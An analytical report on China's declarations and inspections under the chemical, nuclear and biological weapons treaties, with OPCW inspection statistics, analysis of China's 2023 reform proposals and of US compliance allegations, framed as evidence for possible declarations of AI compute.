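# China's declaration and inspection record under the chemical, nuclear and biological weapons regimes, and what it suggests for AI compute declarations

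## What China has promised to declare and whom it must let in

China is a party to the main treaties on chemical, nuclear and biological weapons. It regularly reports on its factories, nuclear material and laboratories to international bodies, and it admits foreign inspectors to some of these places. The oldest reports date from the late 1980s. Inspectors check the legally required reports on site, but nobody checks the voluntary ones.

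Some people who work on AI governance want governments to declare their AI compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the data centres that house them. A declaration would give the number, location, ownership and use of a state's chips. No treaty requires one, so the nearest evidence of how China would handle such a duty is how it has handled its duties to declare under the chemical, nuclear and biological weapons regimes.

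### Declarations and what inspectors can do with them

A declaration is a state's formal report to a treaty body or to other states on its own facilities, materials or activities. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the 1997 treaty that bans chemical weapons, has the most elaborate declaration system. Its members report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They list the sites that handle scheduled chemicals, which are the toxic chemicals and precursors on the convention's three lists. The lists are ordered by the risk the chemicals pose to the treaty and the extent of their peaceful use. Members also list "other chemical production facilities", which are plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals above a set tonnage.

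A routine inspection is a planned visit to a declared site and does not imply an accusation. At a chemical plant, it opens with a briefing that the plant's staff write and present, according to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which helps American firms prepare for these visits. The inspectors then compare the briefing with what they find on site.

Nuclear inspections work more like an audit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, the accounting checks and inspections that verify nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under its agreement with Beijing, which the agency published in French as *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), China keeps records of the material and inspectors check them with their own measurements. For each accounting area, the inspectors calculate the difference between the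 recorded and actual stock, with a margin of error.

All of this tests correctness, which is whether what a state declared is true. Completeness, which is whether the state declared everything it should have, is much harder to check. Inspectors who doubt a declared tonnage can go to the plant and look at the tanks, but they have no address to go to if they wonder whether a second plant exists. They also learn very little about undeclared sites from clean visits to declared ones.

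Inspections that rely on a state's own declarations can fail badly, as they did in Syria. IAEA inspectors had not visited the reactor Syria was building at al-Kibar before Israel bombed it in September 2007, because nothing Syria had declared pointed to it. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) still finds Syria in violation for never declaring the reactor.

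Governments have created two partial remedies. After 1997 the IAEA began to offer states an Additional Protocol, which widens what a state reports and where inspectors may go. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities". Under the chemical treaty, one member can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The OPCW has never carried one out. In most cases the United States would try diplomacy first, according to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024).

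### The six instruments

Six instruments require or invite China to report. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. China counts as a nuclear-weapon state, so it first accepted safeguards by choice. Under its voluntary-offer agreement, China lists civil facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect.

| Instrument | Date | Legally binding? | What China reports | How often | To whom | Who may inspect |
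|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | In force 29 April 1997 | Yes | Any past chemical weapons programme, abandoned chemical weapons on its soil, scheduled chemicals, other chemical production facilities | Once at the start, then yearly | OPCW | OPCW, at declared sites routinely and at any site after a challenge |
| Voluntary-offer safeguards agreement | In force 18 September 1989 | Yes, but China can end it on six months' notice | A list of civil nuclear facilities, with design details and material accounts for those the IAEA selects | Accounts regularly; the list whenever China changes it | IAEA | IAEA, at facilities it picks from the list |
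| Additional Protocol | Signed 31 December 1998, in force 28 March 2002 | Yes | Further nuclear information, chiefly on dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons | Regular updates | IAEA | IAEA, with narrower rights than under the standard protocol |
| INFCIRC/549, the plutonium guidelines | Agreed 1997 | No | Civil plutonium holdings | Yearly | IAEA, which circulates the figures | Nobody |
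| NPT action plan | 2010 | No | Nuclear policy, disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses | For the treaty's review meetings, with no yearly date | The other NPT members | Nobody |
| Confidence-building measures (CBMs) under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Exchange began 1987 | No | Laboratories, biodefence work and related matters | Yearly | A UN office, for the other members | Nobody |

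INFCIRC/549 is the IAEA document series in which nine states agreed to publish their civil plutonium holdings each year. The figure of most interest is separated plutonium, which has been chemically extracted from spent reactor fuel and can therefore be used in fresh fuel or in weapons. CBMs are yearly information forms that BWC members agreed to exchange. The State Department calls them "politically binding", which means a member that skips a year breaks a political commitment but does not violate the law.

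The column on legal force can mislead. The 1989 agreement is a binding treaty, but it binds China only to follow a procedure. China decides which facilities go on the list, may remove them later, and may withdraw nuclear material from a selected facility by notifying the agency. The preamble describes the agreement's purpose as "necessarily different" (nécessairement différent) from that of agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. The inspectors' formal objective is to detect unpermitted removals of significant quantities of nuclear material from the selected facilities. China does not breach the agreement by leaving a military reactor off the list.

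Whether a declaration is complete depends on what China promised to report. China can report everything it promised to and still leave out most of what a foreign government would like to know. Hiding a plant that a treaty required it to list is a different failing and needs a different remedy.

### Who prepares the reports in Beijing

The chemical system has the largest bureaucracy. Each CWC member must have a National Authority, and China's is a standing meeting of several ministries, with an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that handles daily work. Provinces have their own implementation bodies, and some areas with big chemical industries have them down to the county level, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Hong Kong and Macao file through the central government. China's regulations on controlled chemicals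 date from 1995, two years before the treaty took effect.

The China Atomic Energy Authority is the IAEA's counterpart on nuclear matters. It hosted the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, when he visited China, and signed the agreements (World Nuclear News, *IAEA strengthens cooperation with China*). The Foreign Ministry handles the diplomatic reports and the biological forms. It published China's national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, which follows a framework that the five nuclear-weapon states agreed on in 2013.

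The military's role is the least visible. Information on defence laboratories and old weapons sites has to come from the armed forces, whose arms control offices work alongside the diplomats. The Foreign Ministry's account of how China implements the chemical treaty refers only to "relevant government departments" and names no military body. Its wider overview, *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), mentions a national authority for the chemical treaty but none for the biological one. A factory manager who skips a chemical declaration probably breaks Chinese law, but it is hard to see who in China would be breaking any law if the yearly plutonium figures did not appear.

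### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each instrument: whether China filed a report, whether it filed on time, whether the report was complete, and whether inspectors got access.

It is easy to check whether a state has filed, because the receiving bodies publish either the reports or lists of who has sent them. Checking whether it filed on time requires a deadline, and the chemical treaty has the clearest ones. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) gives the calendar: figures for the past year are due by 31 March, and plans for the coming year are due by early October for the most dangerous chemicals (Schedule 1) and by 1 November for Schedules 2 and 3. China's figures for 2024 arrived on 12 and 21 March 2025. Meeting the deadline counts somewhat in China's favour, since 25 of the 101 states that had reported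 on 2024 by March 2026 had missed it. But a late filing is weak evidence of concealment, since Belgium was one of the 25, by a single day, and nobody suspects it of hiding nerve agent. The NPT reports have no yearly due date, so whether one is late is a matter of judgement.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a declaration is complete. If inspectors can visit only the listed sites, or there are no inspectors, the entry for completeness should be "unknown". Specific evidence of a missing item can change it to "no", but almost nothing could justify a "yes".

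Only the chemical treaty and the two IAEA agreements give inspectors a right to enter China. Inspectors have no such right under the other three instruments, so the absence of refusals there is not evidence that China admits inspectors. Even under the IAEA agreements, China must consent to each inspector the agency proposes and can object to one at any time. If repeated refusals obstructed inspections, the agency's Director General would refer the matter to its Board of Governors. Outsiders might learn little about an ordinary dispute, because the agency may publish nothing it learns in China except summary information on the nuclear material, and publishing even that requires a Board decision and China's consent.

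### Two governments as witnesses

Much of the public evidence comes from Beijing or from Washington. Both have reasons to shade it.

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper that the State Council Information Office published in November 2025, is the fullest recent Chinese account. It argues China's case, and much of its chemical chapter is a complaint about the weapons that Japan left in China, but it also contains checkable numbers. It reports 701 OPCW inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities. The Foreign Ministry's later figures, 710 by March 2025 and more than 726 by July, are consistent with that total. China would gain little by inflating the number, because the OPCW knows how many teams it has sent and could correct it. The claim that China files its declarations promptly also fits the OPCW's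 own list of dates. The statement that China "strictly fulfills its international obligations" is little evidence of compliance, because a government would print it whether or not it were true.

The American counterpart is the State Department's yearly compliance report, which US law requires. The department writes it with the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence, drawing on intelligence, inspection results, open sources and diplomatic exchanges. Some findings appear only in secret annexes. The report's wording is more careful than press coverage tends to suggest. "Violation" means the United States has decided a state broke a binding obligation, while "concern" means it has reason to suspect a breach but factual or legal doubt remains. For voluntary commitments, officials write "adherence" instead of "compliance".

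China mostly falls in the middle of this scale. On biological weapons, the 2025 edition raises concerns about toxin research and notes a lack of information on whether China dismantled what Washington believes was an offensive programme. In its separate 2024 report on chemical weapons, the U.S. State Department certifies four states as non-compliant (Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria) but says only that it "cannot certify" China as compliant. The stated reason is research on toxins and on drugs such as fentanyl that could serve as weapons. The chapter on China contains no complaint about late or missing industrial declarations.

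If a hostile government with satellites doesn't object to China's declarations, that is decent evidence that they are in order, or at least that any gaps are hard to see. For the same reason, what either government admits against its own interest deserves more weight than what it alleges. American officials write that China has submitted the biological forms every year since 1989, which broadly matches China's own account that it first did so in 1988.

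The allegations are harder to use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, a critique of the 2020 edition, objected that officials hinted at Chinese nuclear tests without presenting evidence and left the details in a classified annex. The federation has its own politics, and the piece is openly hostile to the first Trump administration's arms control policy, but this criticism of the published text was correct.

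The United States went further on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that China had prepared nuclear tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had carried one out on 22 June 2020. Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, also report that the body monitoring the test ban replied that its system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test that day. The system can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes and above, so it could miss a smaller one. DiNanno also alleged that China muffles the seismic signal by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large cavern.

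On 23 February another official, Christopher Yeaw, added that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the Lop Nur test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China's ambassador called the accusation "completely unfounded" and a pretext for American testing. Seismologists can debate the claim now that a date and magnitude are public, but they cannot settle it by inspecting the site because the test-ban treaty, which provides for inspections, is not in force. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

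The compliance report of April 2025 contained none of this. Nearly five years after the alleged explosion, it repeated a general concern about China's testing moratorium and stated that there were no new issues to report in the unclassified edition. An accusation missing from the public text may still be in an annex, so a lack of public American accusations about Chinese declarations offers only limited reassurance.

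## Chemical industry declarations and OPCW inspections of Chinese plants

Chinese companies have more to report under the Chemical Weapons Convention than under any of the other five instruments. The yearly declarations cover civilian industry because many of the chemicals used in weapons are also used in inks, plastics, pesticides and flame retardants, and a ban that covered only armies would leave factories free to make them. China's State Council Information Office claims that China has more declared industrial facilities, and has received more inspections, than any other country.

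### What a plant has to report

Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no civilian use. They include warfare agents such as sarin and mustard gas, along with their closest precursors. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ink solvent but is one chemical step from mustard gas. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

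Most declared plants handle none of these. They are other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), which are declared because a factory that makes pesticides could, with some re-equipping, make chemical weapons. The treaty's Verification Annex, posted on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets the thresholds. A site must be declared if, in the previous year, it synthesised more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals or any plant there made more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

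The entry for an OCPF is short. It gives the site's name, owner and address, its main activities, the rough number of relevant plants, and a production band (under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000, or above 10,000). The state doesn't have to list the individual products.

### Filing on time

Chinese companies file their declarations online, and the government then sends a national declaration to the OPCW in The Hague. According to the government's annual implementation report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)* ("Report on China's Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention"), online filing began with the declaration of plans for 2016, using a new version of the OPCW's software that let companies enter their data and authorities at each level manage it.

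The OPCW publishes the filing dates. The first row below comes from its *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) and the others from the list it issued in April 2026.

| Declaration | Deadline | China filed | Late filers, among states with something to declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities in 2023 | 30 March 2024 | 28 March 2024 | 20 of 88 |
| Activities in 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 12 and 21 March 2025 | 21 of 90 |
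| Schedule 1 plans for 2026 | 2 October 2025 | 15 September 2025 | 3 of 24 |
| Schedule 2 and 3 plans for 2026 | 1 November 2025 | 31 October 2025 | 2 of 37 |
| Activities in 2025 | 31 March 2026 | By the deadline | Not yet known |

China met all of these deadlines, twice with two days or less to spare. The OPCW counts a whole submission as on time even if only one part of it arrives by the deadline. Every part of China's declaration for its 2023 activities is dated 28 March, so all of it was on time. For 2015, the evidence is China's own statement that it filed in March and September.

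A state can also file on time but send an old list. OPCW (2025) reports that states updated 99.5% of the world's OCPF entries in 2024. China has so many of these entries that the figure could not have been that high if China had sent an old list, though an updated list can still be wrong.

### How many plants, and how many visits

In March 2015 China declared 1,425 industrial facilities. Of these, 38 were Schedule 2 sites, 176 were Schedule 3 sites, and 1,211 were in the fourth category of controlled chemicals under Chinese law, which corresponds to the OCPFs. The next year's edition, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, gives 1,347 facilities, or 26% of the world total. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2016* (2017) lists 5,220 declared facilities worldwide, which is consistent with that percentage. The Chinese count had fallen by 78 in a year, but an outside observer could not tell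 whether this was due to closures, mergers or corrected entries.

More recent Chinese statements give China's rank but not its number of declarable facilities. The world total grew from 5,184 at the end of 2016 to 5,502 at the end of 2024, but the OPCW breaks down the later figure by type of plant, not by country. If China still has about a quarter of the total, it has about 1,400 facilities, but that is a guess.

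Inspection numbers are easier to compare. The worldwide figures here are sums of the OPCW's yearly totals.

| Period | Industry inspections in China | Industry inspections worldwide | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 28 | 241 | 12% |
| 2018 to 2022 | 75 | 804 | 9% |
| 1997 to the end of 2024 | 508 | 4,762 | 11% |

China has had about a quarter of the plants and about a tenth of the OPCW inspections. Most of the gap comes from a rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

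The figure of 75 comes from the position paper on industry verification that China (2023) submitted to the treaty's review conference, and the period it covers includes the pandemic. Worldwide, industry inspections dropped from 241 in 2019 to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. If China had as many inspections in each of 2018 and 2019 as it did in 2016, only 19 would have taken place there from 2020 to 2022, about 6% of the world total for those years. That suggests China was harder to enter than most places during the pandemic. China says it made exceptions to keep inspections going, opening five temporary points of entry, letting teams in during official holidays and hosting inspections over two consecutive weeks.

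Frequent inspections have since resumed. In October 2024 China (2024) told the OPCW's Executive Council that its 500th industry inspection would take place the following month, and by the end of December the count was 508. The OPCW (2024) had finished 175 of its 200 industry inspections for the year by 31 October, so nine of the remaining 25 were in China. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also records the 500th inspection in its yearbook, so China is not the only source for the count.

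### The limit of 20 visits a year

The OPCW is supposed to choose Schedule 2 sites for repeat inspections according to risk. A computer selects Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs by weighted random draw. Under the Verification Annex, the weighting for OCPFs is based on the geographical spread of inspections, what the OPCW knows about the site, and proposals from member states. No site may receive more than two OCPF inspections a year.

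Each country's Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections are also capped. Their combined number in one year may not exceed three plus 5% of the sites the country has declared in those two groups, or 20, whichever is lower. The cap reaches 20 at 340 declared sites, and declaring more sites does not raise it.

| Declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites | Three plus 5% | Most visits allowed in a year | Highest average chance of a visit for one site |
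|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,387 (China in 2015) | 72 | 20 | 1.4% |

China was at the limit of 20 inspections in 2016. Inspectors went to seven Schedule 3 sites and 13 OCPFs that year, according to *On-site Inspections by OPCW*, a chapter of the Chinese government's report for 2016. Without the fixed ceiling, the 5% formula would have allowed about 72, based on the previous year's list of sites.

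At 20 visits a year, a Chinese plant in these two groups would be inspected about once in 69 years on average, with about a 13% chance of at least one visit in a decade. The OPCW's weighting makes some plants more likely to be selected than others. The smallest phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine plants are on the list but not open to routine inspection, which slightly raises the odds for the rest.

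In 2016 the OPCW carried out 188 inspections at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs worldwide, 20 of them in China. The other 168 were spread across roughly 3,200 inspectable sites outside China, a rate of about 5%. A site outside China was more than three times as likely to be inspected as one inside.

This limit doesn't apply to Schedule 2 sites. The OPCW carried out eight Schedule 2 inspections in China in 2016, equal to about one in five of the 38 sites on the 2015 list. Worldwide, it inspected 42 of 200 such sites, also about one in five. So China's plants get ordinary scrutiny for the more dangerous chemicals but very little for the less dangerous ones.

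Many Chinese plants have probably never been inspected. Even if each of the 508 industry inspections had gone to a different site, more than 900 of the 1,425 facilities on the 2015 list would be left. The true number is probably higher, because Schedule 2 sites get repeat inspections. By the end of 2016 the OPCW had carried out 784 Schedule 2 inspections at only 374 sites.

Governments agreed on the ceiling before the treaty opened for signature in 1993, and it limits inspections in any country with more than 340 sites, so none of this is evasion by China. But the ceiling also means that the state with the most plants has the smallest share of them inspected, and a fixed ceiling on data centre inspections would have the same effect.

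### Twenty-four hours on site

The OPCW must give at least 120 hours' notice before its team reaches an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). The team then has up to 24 hours for the inspection, unless China agrees to an extension. It must check the plant's declaration and verify that nobody there is making Schedule 1 chemicals.

Inspectors have limited rights at these sites. They may look at the plants that make the declared chemicals, but China can manage their access by shielding equipment or papers it considers sensitive. They must agree with their hosts on how much of the rest of the site they can see, and they also need agreement to see records or send samples to an outside laboratory. China could therefore turn down many requests without breaking the treaty.

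The OPCW doesn't publish what happened at individual Chinese plants, but some of its statements cover all inspections worldwide. It reported that its teams met their mandated aims at all inspections in 2016, including the 28 at Chinese industrial sites. In 2024 it recorded no "uncertainties" at any of its 200 industry inspections. An outright refusal at a Chinese plant in either year would be hard to reconcile with those statements.

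China's record on combined inspections is another small sign of cooperation. The OPCW saves money by combining two inspections in one trip, which requires the host's consent. At the end of 2016 it named five countries with inspectable plants that had not agreed: Azerbaijan, Georgia, Pakistan, Russia and Vietnam. China was not among them, and its own report for that year mentions five inspections in a row. The 28 industry visits took inspectors to ten provinces and municipalities, with nine in Jiangsu, five in Zhejiang and four in Shandong.

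Inspection teams seldom take samples. In 2016 they did so at 11 of 241 industry inspections worldwide, including one of the 28 in China, at a Schedule 2 site. In 2024 they did so at six worldwide. Inspectors therefore mostly compare a declaration with the pipes, tanks and paperwork on site, which is a decent way to catch a wrong address or a misdescribed plant but would be less likely to catch a company that had spent the five days' notice cleaning up.

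### Mistakes, and who hears about them

Errors in declarations are common everywhere. In 11 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, inspectors raised an issue that needed further attention, and after 108 they recommended that the state put more information in its declarations. Inspectors made another three trips to plants that the state had wrongly declared and that turned out not to be subject to inspection. There were 14 such trips in 2010 and four in 2016.

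The OPCW does not name states in its yearly figures, so the public cannot tell from them how many of these mistakes were Chinese, or whether any Chinese plant was undeclared or misdeclared. If Chinese plants were average, the 28 inspections in China in 2016 would have produced about two issues needing further attention, since the 241 inspections worldwide produced 19. China wrote in its position paper that all the inspection reports since 2018 showed it "faithfully and earnestly" meeting its obligations. That could be true even if its declarations contained many errors, because a wrong product code is not a violation of the treaty.

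There are hints from the Chinese side that companies make mistakes in their declarations. In 2015 the government assigned its National Chemical Information Center to research product codes so that businesses could choose the right ones. In the position paper, China says chemical enterprises commonly have difficulty identifying the relevant organic chemicals and declaring OCPFs accurately.

The treaty was designed to allow this secrecy, since companies would be reluctant to admit inspectors if competitors could read the results. States can classify what they send to the OPCW, and 78% of the 10,468 pages of declarations and related documents it received from members in 2016 were classified. Eight states have declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, and the OPCW still refers to one of them as "a State Party" because that government asked it to keep its name confidential.

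Other governments can see more than the public because any member can ask the OPCW for the lists of OCPFs, including each site's name, owner and address. The United States can therefore compare China's list with its own intelligence to look for missing plants. This gives some weight to the lack of complaints about industrial declarations in the US compliance report. Such comparisons are about the best check on completeness that exists, though they would miss a plant that no foreign government knows about.

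The OPCW also checks declarations without inspectors, by comparing the figures that the exporting and importing countries each declare for a shipment of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical. In principle this would expose a state that was importing precursors in secret, but the figures often disagree. States reported 807 transfers above the declaration threshold for 2023, and 567 of them, or 70%, showed a discrepancy. The rate for 2015 was 69%. China attributes this to differences in how countries add up their customs data, and says that OPCW meetings have reached the same conclusion. That is plausible, given that 89 states had mismatches, but so many mismatches also make a real diversion very hard to distinguish from bad bookkeeping.

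China files its industry declarations, files them on time, and lets inspectors in, so it does well on three of the four questions. Whether the declarations are complete remains unknown.

### What China asked for in 2023

The position paper was one of three that China took to the 2023 review conference, along with a national implementation report, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Some of its nine numbered points are in tension with others.

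Several are about getting declarations right. Citing the OPCW's inspection findings, China lists the items that states most often declare falsely:

- a plant's main activities
- its production capacity for Schedule 2 chemicals
- the product group codes of its organic chemicals
- the approximate number of plants on a site that make organic chemicals, or ones containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine

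Most of these look like clerical errors, and China wants clearer OPCW guidelines for each. The exception is capacity, which a clerk might well misjudge but which is also the figure someone cheating would have reason to understate.

In 2018 China compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 organic chemicals, listing their names, registry numbers, formulas, product codes and main uses, and whether each contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. It cross-checked the catalogue with the OPCW, issued it in 2019 and made it free to download, so a company that is unsure whether it has to declare a product can look it up. China also proposed that the OPCW build a similar database for everyone. This looks like a useful technical fix, and it makes omissions harder to excuse, in China and elsewhere.

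China also argues that the OPCW should reassess the risk of plants handling Schedule 2B04 chemicals and inspect them less often. These chemicals have a phosphorus atom bonded to a methyl, ethyl or propyl group, as do sarin and several other nerve agents. Manufacturers also use them as flame retardants, and demand has risen as buyers turn away from the older halogenated kind. Plants handling 2B04 chemicals now make up 60 to 70% of all declared Schedule 2 facilities. China adds that some Schedule 2 chemicals no longer fit the treaty's description of the group because industry now makes them in large commercial quantities.

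There is a fair case for this, because if two-thirds of Schedule 2 sites make flame retardants for sofas and cables, returning to them every few years keeps inspectors from looking at something more worrying. The case against is that the risk comes from the chemistry, which is the same whatever the product is sold for. Dimethyl methylphosphonate, a common flame retardant of this type, is a known starting material for sarin. The OPCW remains concerned about the group and is still asking Syria to explain a 2B04 chemical that inspectors detected at a government research centre in 2018.

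China's second proposed change is to treat a site as unvisited again once enough time has passed since its first inspection. When the OPCW selects OCPFs to inspect, it gives priority to sites it has never visited, and small countries are running out of those. China cites an OPCW estimate that the number of states with unvisited OCPFs will fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years, which would concentrate inspections in the countries with the most plants.

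China's argument rests on the treaty text, which lists "equitable geographical distribution" as a factor in the draw. An inspection from 2003 is also weak evidence about a plant today. But the proposal would move visits away from China. If China is still at its limit of 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections, the change it warns about cannot increase that number, while the proposal could reduce it.

What counts as "equitable" also depends on whether inspections are compared by country or by plant. China hosts many inspections, but Asia as a whole receives fewer than its share of plants would imply. In 2016 Asia had 58% of the world's inspectable sites and received 45% of the industry inspections, while the group made up mainly of Western countries had 32% of the sites and received 40%. Spreading visits more evenly among countries would widen that gap.

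China supports its case with a 2011 guideline that no state should go more than about eight years between industry inspections. If the OPCW applied that interval to individual plants instead of countries, China's 1,387 Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs would need about 173 visits a year, which is most of the number the organisation now makes worldwide.

In a third group of requests, China asks for less "arbitrary discretion" in how OPCW staff evaluate inspection results, a better way to settle disagreements, and approval by member states for any temporary measure. The selection method for OCPFs that came into use in 2012 was a temporary measure, which the OPCW (2011) introduced while its members tried to agree on a permanent one. A strict approval rule would give every government, including China's, more say over how the computer selects plants for inspection.

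The paper could be an attempt to repair the inspection system or to reduce the inspection burden. On a generous reading, China hosts more inspectors than any other country, has spent money on getting its declarations right, and wants the OPCW to stop spending its limited budget on flame retardants. China also made proposals that could work against it. It suggested that repeat visits could focus on plants where earlier inspectors had found problems, and on plants whose output or number of facilities had changed a lot. Any country with a large and changing chemical industry would have many plants of the second kind.

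On a suspicious reading, China has bundled the helpful proposals with ones that would cut visits to its own plants, and uses the language of fairness to hide that a Chinese OCPF is already much less likely to be visited than a foreign one. Both readings fit the text. The proposals on distribution look self-interested in an ordinary way, like a frequently audited company's views on how the tax office should choose its targets. They don't show that China has anything to hide, because a government with a secret weapons plant would not declare it, and so would gain little from fewer visits to declared flame-retardant factories.

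In its October 2024 statement, China promised to take part "constructively" in reforming industry inspections and again called for a more balanced distribution of inspection resources. That year, OPCW members discussed the method for assessing risk at Schedule 2 sites, the selection of OCPFs, and an increase in the notice that inspectors must give.

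## China's past chemical weapons programme and its military chemical facilities

The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers armed forces. A state that joins must declare any chemical weapons it holds and any plant that has made them since 1946, then destroy both under OPCW inspection. This part of China's record is harder to follow than its factory declarations because China has published so little about it.

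### The declaration of 1997

When the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, China declared that it had dismantled a small offensive programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* (2024). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Overview* adds that China declared small plants that had made warfare agents and a defensive programme, which the treaty allows. China is not listed among the countries that declared a stockpile. *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific* (Forman and Kelle, 2022) names only Russia, South Korea and the United States as possessors in that region.

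China presents itself as a victim of chemical weapons, so admitting to a past programme was awkward, and nobody outside the country had forced it to. That counts in favour of the declaration's honesty, though a state hiding a large programme might also admit to a small one.

It isn't clear how many plants China had. The United Nations says 14 states, including China, declared a total of 97 former production facilities, but it doesn't give a figure for each country. The Nuclear Threat Initiative refers to China's plants in the plural, so there were at least two. They were probably larger than laboratories, because the treaty's definition of a production facility excludes plants that could make less than a tonne of agent a year.

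For each plant, the state tells the OPCW what it has done to close and disable it, then files a destruction plan and yearly progress reports. Inspectors check the work, and the OPCW's Director-General certifies that the plant has been destroyed or converted to peaceful use. The OPCW had certified 79 of the 97 plants by the end of 2014 (OPCW, 2015). By the end of 2018 all 97 were finished, with 74 destroyed and 23 converted, so China's must have been finished by then. They were probably finished well before that, since OPCW (2018) reports that OPCW inspectors visited production facilities only in Iraq, Russia and Syria in 2017.

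The Arms Control Association writes that "over 500 inspections" verified the dismantling of China's programme. This is almost certainly a mistake, because 508 is the number of OPCW inspections at Chinese civilian factories by the end of 2024. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) gives a total of 621 inspections by April 2023. Of these, 475 fell under Article VI, the part of the treaty on permitted activities, and the other 146 concerned Japanese weapons, which leaves no obvious room for visits to the old weapons plants. China either leaves those early visits out of the total or counts them under Article VI. The Director-General's certificates are therefore better evidence of destruction than any inspection count.

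The certificates cover only the plants that China declared, so they don't show whether the list was complete. The Foreign Ministry's chapter on declarations doesn't mention the former weapons plants.

### The military laboratories

The treaty lets members make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. A state may hold at most one tonne in total. It may run a "single small-scale facility" and one other site that makes up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.

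China declared one facility of each type, both at the military's Institute of Chemical Defence in Beijing. According to *Submission of National Declarations to OPCW*, a chapter of the government's report for 2016, China declares each March what the two sites did in the previous year, and each September what they plan to make in the next year. The chapter gives no quantities.

In July 2016 China told the OPCW that it would close and dismantle the small-scale facility, citing safety. But according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the OPCW made a "technical visit" to the institute's single small-scale facility in June 2019, and China received one Schedule 1 inspection in 2022. China also filed Schedule 1 plans for 2026, so it still has at least one declared site. The dismantling may have taken years, or China may have built a replacement. A replacement seems likelier, since a new facility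 would give the OPCW a reason for a technical visit, but this is a guess.

The 2022 inspection deserves some weight. China received only 15 inspections of its permitted chemical activities that year because of the pandemic, and one was at a Schedule 1 site. None of its 39 inspections in 2016 was at such a site, according to *On-site Inspections by OPCW*. The institute is also fairly used to foreigners. It has hosted OPCW training courses for officials from other member states, and one of its laboratories has been on the OPCW's list of designated laboratories since 1998.

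China also files a yearly report on its programme for protecting troops and civilians against chemical attack. The treaty requires every member to do this, but inspectors don't verify the reports. The Foreign Ministry says China has filed one every year since 2002 but gives no information about the treaty's first five years, so China may have filed irregularly or not at all in that period.

### What the United States has alleged

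American accusations about Chinese chemical weapons were once much more serious than they are now. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012), the Pentagon told Congress in March 1999 that China was believed to have an advanced programme covering research, production and weaponisation, and a stock that included all the traditional agents. If this was right, China's 1997 declaration was badly incomplete, because it listed only a former programme and no stockpile.

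The Pentagon repeated the charge that China had an advanced chemical weapons programme in January 2001. In March 2002 Carl Ford, the State Department's head of intelligence, told a Senate committee that the Chinese military had advanced plans for chemical warfare. Two days later a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman replied that China had no chemical weapons and strictly observed the treaty.

By 2003 the US was accusing China of having an advanced chemical weapons research and development programme, according to the Arms Control Association. A few years later a US official said that China kept the ability to mobilise its industry for chemical weapons production. On whether it still had an offensive research programme, she said "we simply do not have enough information", AFP reported. The mobilisation claim is a weak accusation, since any country with a large chemical industry could turn some of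 it to weapons in a war.

The State Department's chemical compliance report for 2015 covered Iran, Iraq, Russia and Syria but not China. The department said it could not certify that Iran had met its duty to declare its former production facilities, so Washington was still willing to raise such gaps where it thought it had grounds. The Pentagon's 1999 claims would have implied the same kind of gap for China. China's absence from the report suggests that American officials had lost confidence in those claims, or at least no longer wanted to make them in public.

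The public versions of these statements gave no address for an undeclared Chinese plant and offered no samples. Without the classified evidence, an outsider can't tell whether the original claims were wrong, whether China ended a hidden programme, or whether the evidence was too thin to justify repeating the claims.

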